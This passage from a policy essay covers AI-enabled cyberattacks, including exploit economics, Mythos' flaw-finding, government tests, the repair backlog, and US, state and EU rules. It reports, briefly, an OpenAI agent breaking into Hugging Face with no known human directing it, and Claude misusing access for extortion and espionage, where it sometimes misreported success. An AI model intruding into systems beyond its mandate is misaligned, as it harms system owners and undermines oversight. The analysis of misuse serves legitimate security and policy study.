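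A law requiring chatbots to disclose who is paying for them, and what they were told to argue, would give voters more useful information than one requiring them to disclose that they are chatbots. The same rule could cover paid canvassers and influencers, so the law would not have to define AI.

Fake crowds are the exception. An "AI" label does little to weaken a single argument, but it should destroy the impression that 500 separate people agree. Lawmakers therefore have a good reason to distinguish accounts run by people from accounts run by machines. But the operators of fake crowds are the least likely to label them, so somebody else would have to check. Platforms could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. That would also burden a government employee who criticises her boss under a false name, and American courts have protected anonymous political speech since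 well before the internet.

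## Cyberattack: when finding and using software flaws becomes cheap

Breaking into somebody else's computer has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, and an intruder has no free-speech right to defend, unlike someone who posts anonymously about politics. But most people were protected less by the law than by the skill and time an attack required. Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash it, read its data or take it over. Few people had the skill to find such a flaw, and even an expert could need weeks to find one and weeks more to turn it into an *exploit*, a working way to use it.

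*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice that fraudsters faced. An attacker could spend months on one rich target, such as a bank, or use one simple attack on millions of people.

### What a small target is worth

Carlini and colleagues use a simple model of a criminal's profit:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

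The last term is mostly skilled labour. Unlike the fraudster in the break-even calculation, who pays for every attempt, this attacker pays once for each program and spreads the cost over all its users. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. The invented figures below assume an attacker makes 50 cents per user on average.

| Target | Users | Cost of the exploit | Income | Profit |
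|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, human experts | 10 million | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Obscure program, human experts | 10,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | −$45,000 |
| Obscure program, AI | 10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

The obscure program would need 100,000 users to be worth attacking at the experts' price, but only 2,000 at the AI's. A gang that broke into a thousand such programs would earn as much as it would from the popular one. Obscure programs also tend to have weaker defences, because nobody has bothered to attack them.

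AI could also raise the profit per victim by reading each victim's files to find what that person would pay most to protect. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, make much the same threat to everyone because reading the files would take far too much labour. But a victim with good backups has little reason to pay to have files unlocked.

Carlini and colleagues expected language models to do this reading. They tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. It also found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its answers were correct. Conventional software found about half as many and was right less than 70% of the time. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, so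 using a model would pay only if a stolen password was worth more than about 40 cents. Prices were also falling fast. A small model from 2024 was more accurate than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

A model's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If a tenth of the attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income. Carlini and colleagues did not expect the models of 2025 to help the best-funded state hackers, because human experts were still better at finding flaws, but that changed within a year.

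### Mythos and the price of a search

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash other people's machines remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services rely on. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

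A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Many criminal gangs could afford either search, but they would still have to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the one in FFmpeg would have been hard to exploit.

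Mythos was also much better than earlier models at building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Legislators therefore can't ban "hacking models" as a separate product the way the EU banned nudify apps.

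Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, Mythos also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that the first version had failed to solve.

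The simulated networks had nobody defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding supports the prediction about small targets better than fears about banks.

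In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier complains that journalists repeated the company's claims uncritically, and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Outsiders could check very little in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret. But the institute did measure a gap on the simulated network, where Mythos completed 22 steps on average and the next best model completed 16. If Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well, there is more reason to worry, because holding back one model would achieve very little.

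### Who has used AI to break in

Until 2025, attackers mostly used AI as an assistant. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while AI-driven deception of people was already common. In some of the real cases, the hacking groups Forest Blizzard and Salmon Typhoon, which Microsoft links to Russia and China, used language models to gather information. In another, a criminal group asked ChatGPT for help while moving around in a victim's cloud account.

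Two cases later that year went much further. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude studied the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Carlini and colleagues had predicted very similar tailored extortion a few months before. In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes wrongly reported that it had obtained working passwords.

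Anthropic could describe these attacks because the attackers used its servers. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, so the published cases probably underrepresent attacks of that kind.

By September 2026, an OpenAI agent had also hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). There was no obvious criminal behind the intrusion, which was one of several such incidents that AI companies disclosed last summer.

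### How much harm AI adds

None of this shows how much more damage hackers do because of AI. Guo and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that intrusions rose 75% in a year, but that figure doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make that separation. For each of nine types of attack, they first estimated the yearly damage if attackers made little or no use of AI, from past cases and intelligence about threats. They then asked how the estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two standard hacking tests. Each estimate is roughly a product of four numbers:

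expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Several modest changes can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings in 30% more attackers, lets each of them try 50% more often, improves their chance of success by 20% and raises the damage from each successful attack by 10%. The expected damage would then be almost 2.6 times as high.

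Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 added risk in seven of the nine cases, and that no single factor explained most of the increase. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Nine experts gave estimates for one type of attack, and most of the other estimates came from language models simulating experts. The human experts disagreed much more about how many people would attack, and how often, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. That disagreement is about what criminals choose to do, so a better laboratory test of a model's skill would not settle it. The estimates also predate Mythos.

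Defenders can also use the formula. If better repairs halved the chance of success and better backups halved the damage, expected damage in the example would fall to about two thirds of its original level, even with the AI.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A defender can run the same search as an attacker for the same price. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The company gave Mythos to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other large organisations, then to more than 40 others that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use.

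The head start helps only if somebody repairs what the model finds. Organisations with their own engineers did this well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. But much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives early figures for more than 1,000 such projects. Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count of reports and repairs on the same day. The later figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck.

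| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI had found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's public list showed 202 repairs, but its summary page gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Even on the higher count, maintainers had repaired only about one in six of the flaws they had been told about, and they had been told about roughly a tenth of the total.

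Human labour limits how fast flaws are repaired, because somebody has to confirm that each one is real, write a report, design a repair and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If volunteers can repair four flaws a month and AI finds ten, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by six a month. The May figures also came too early to judge fairly, because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a finder publishes the details.

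Some of the findings were not worth repairing. When independent security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious, about 91% were real but only 62% were serious. Among flaws on the public list that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one. The same error rate burdens defenders more than criminals, because a criminal can ignore a false alarm but a volunteer maintainer has to investigate it.

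Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that attackers would benefit more than defenders in the short term, partly for this kind of reason. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to repair every flaw that matters and persuade users to install the repairs. Publishing a repair also helps attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was, and Mythos can turn a published flaw into an exploit. A hospital that waits two months to update its software takes a greater risk when an exploit takes a night to write.

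Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage. They can search a program for flaws before anyone uses it, and once they remove a flaw, no attacker can use it. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed software random data until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard tool of defence, although some people had feared they would help attackers.

How well this works depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that an attacker would have used. Garrity reports that researchers using AI increasingly find the same flaws as one another, and that maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's list before the company reported them. This overlap is encouraging, but if a program has thousands of flaws and each search finds a different handful, defenders could repair flaws for years without hindering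 attackers much.

Anthropic has since tried to help repair flaws as well as find them. In August it offered $35 million in free use to groups that repair open-source software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as a suggested repair, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. Attackers and defenders ask for the same things, and these products partly solve that problem by limiting what anyone can get, without anyone having to judge their intentions. In October the company added three levels of more direct access for security professionals who pass its checks.

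### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. Section 4 relies entirely on old law. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to enforcing the statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion, wire fraud and other federal crimes against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer.

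Section 4 creates no offence and no extra penalty, so a prosecutor who can't prove that a hacker used AI can still bring the ordinary charge. It is therefore better designed than the proposal for larger fines in AI fraud cases. But it directs prosecutors to pursue a hacker who uses AI before one who does equal damage without it. That is hard to justify except as a warning to others, and hackers paid by a foreign government will rarely be tried in an American court. Section 4 also assumes that a person used AI to commit a crime. American intrusion law generally requires somebody to have acted intentionally, so it applies poorly to the Hugging Face incident if nobody told the agent to break in.

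Section 3 directs officials to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Schuett recommended this kind of capability-based definition, which can cover a small model that a computing-power threshold would miss. But Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the tests and the threshold are classified, whereas the EU publishes its criteria. A developer can therefore ask the government whether its model is covered but cannot check the answer.

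Under a voluntary framework, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This limited release comes before the public launch. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that companies running power grids, for example, can prepare. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval. Just Security notes that the President could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute.

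Section 2 gets less attention but deals with the bottleneck. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate their searches, confirm flaws and decide which to repair first. That could spare a volunteer from receiving the same report from six companies. Other parts of the section would make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. However, the order provides no new money and only asks the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for developing AI that detects flaws.

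### How the voluntary framework worked in practice

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, it temporarily ended all public access to Fable, though the public can now use later versions.

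The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls them "a strained fit" for a model that is already on sale. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to answers a model has not yet written does not count as releasing technology. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the models directly, but Trump's officials had rescinded it in 2025.

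On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, it said. The administration approved a wider launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics with quite different politics concluded that the framework was voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of "licensing/preapproval". The Center for American Progress, which is on the left, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president doing so without public rules, especially one whose administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

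That seems right. If the government can withdraw one company's product overnight, other companies will treat its requests as orders, despite the disclaimer in section 3. Under a licensing statute, developers would at least know what standard they have to meet and could appeal to a judge.

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but refused to publish it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They showed it to staff from large AI companies on 4 August. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller ones did not learn what was in it. The public knows about its contents only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day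 review, the model has to stay in a secure environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

The framework also has no procedure for telling the public about incidents like the one at Hugging Face. One person told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounts to "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

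The government has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test would help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the list of trusted partners. A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as a chance to repair its software, and while the list is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the company fairly.

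### Published duties on developers

California, New York and the EU also put duties on developers, but through public laws with penalties. The table compares these laws with section 3 of the order.

| Rule | Which models it covers | What developers must do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
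| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
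| US order, section 3 | Classified test of hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | None |

SB 53 deals more with catastrophes than with ordinary hacking. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model against 17 hospitals, one after another, would probably meet neither condition. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. That helps explain why, as Axios notes, the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

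The EU's duties fit cyberattacks better. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists offensive hacking as one of four risks they must assess, and serious incidents include major disruption to critical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so nobody knows yet how strictly it will enforce these duties.

These laws mostly require a developer to write down what it will do, and let regulators punish it if it doesn't follow through. None of them forbids releasing a model that is good at hacking. These modest requirements would have changed little about the Mythos release, which Anthropic chose to limit. They would matter more for a developer that preferred not to look for such dangers.

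### Delaying the model or strengthening the target

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into protecting the targets of attacks. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but call society's resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. For computer security, resilience means quick repairs, backups that an intruder can't reach, a second check on every login, and staff who know how to keep a hospital running on paper.

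Such measures work against any attacker, whichever AI model they use, if any. Nobody has to define a frontier model or prove who wrote an exploit. In an earlier essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the main defences should be outside the model, where the context is clearer, because a model often can't tell what its user intends. The AI Security Institute's advice after testing Mythos was similarly conventional: install updates, control who has access and keep good logs.

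But security specialists have given this advice for decades, and many organisations still don't follow it. A small clinic may have no one who understands its computers. A software company rarely pays for the damage a flawed program does to its customers, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. Resilience therefore probably needs law as well, such as a duty on software companies to supply repairs for a set number of years, or public money for volunteers who write widely used code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 takes the first approach, requiring makers of products with digital elements to handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Most of its duties don't apply until December 2027. The Act is technology-neutral, so it covers a flaw whether a person or an AI model discovers it.

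Developers can act much sooner. When Anthropic held Mythos back in April, that one decision kept the model from every criminal who might have paid for it. A campaign to improve passwords could not have done as much in a day. As in automated trading, the harm can happen too fast for anyone to step in, which is a reason to require some controls before release.

A delay is temporary, however. Anthropic expected many companies to build equally capable models soon, and by September OpenAI had released one, Astra, that reached OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk. In roughly five months, defenders fixed at most 421 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic's models had found. More people to do the repairs would have helped more than a longer delay.

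The best argument for duties on developers may therefore be that such duties can help get flaws repaired. A law could require a developer whose model passes a published hacking threshold to give defenders access first, to pay for checking the flaws the model finds, and to report intrusions by its own agents. The first two duties would cost a large company little compared with training the model. The law would have to name AI to impose them, because only the developer can give defenders early access to the model. Neither duty would help much if maintainers were still too busy to read the flaw reports.

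### Models that anyone can download

Duties on developers, like the ban on nudify tools, work less well for models that people can download and run themselves. The White House framework excludes these *open-weight* models, which are cheaper and increasingly popular but not yet as capable as the best American ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

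The exemption has a practical justification, since many of the leading open models are Chinese and their developers have no reason to volunteer for an American review. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Restricting only American open models would mainly send their users to Chinese ones. Defenders benefit from open models too, particularly small organisations that don't qualify for a company's trusted-access programme or can't send confidential code to outside servers.

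Still, the exemption means that an attacker can avoid the framework by choosing a different model, and keep nearly all of the savings in labour. The same weakness ruined the American definition of an autodialler. The EU's rules do cover open models with systemic risk, and they require developers to assess the danger before release, when they can still decide not to publish. The EU can enforce this against a company that does business in Europe, but much less easily against one that only puts a file on the internet.

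Delaying the release of a closed model helps defenders because open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is six months, defenders get about six months before anyone can download something similar. That could be long enough for Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of flaws in a single version of its browser. It is much too short for a water company whose control system is 15 years old and whose supplier has gone out of business. A rule on AI developers can't replace the money that company needs to buy a new system, or the engineer it needs to disconnect the old one from the internet.
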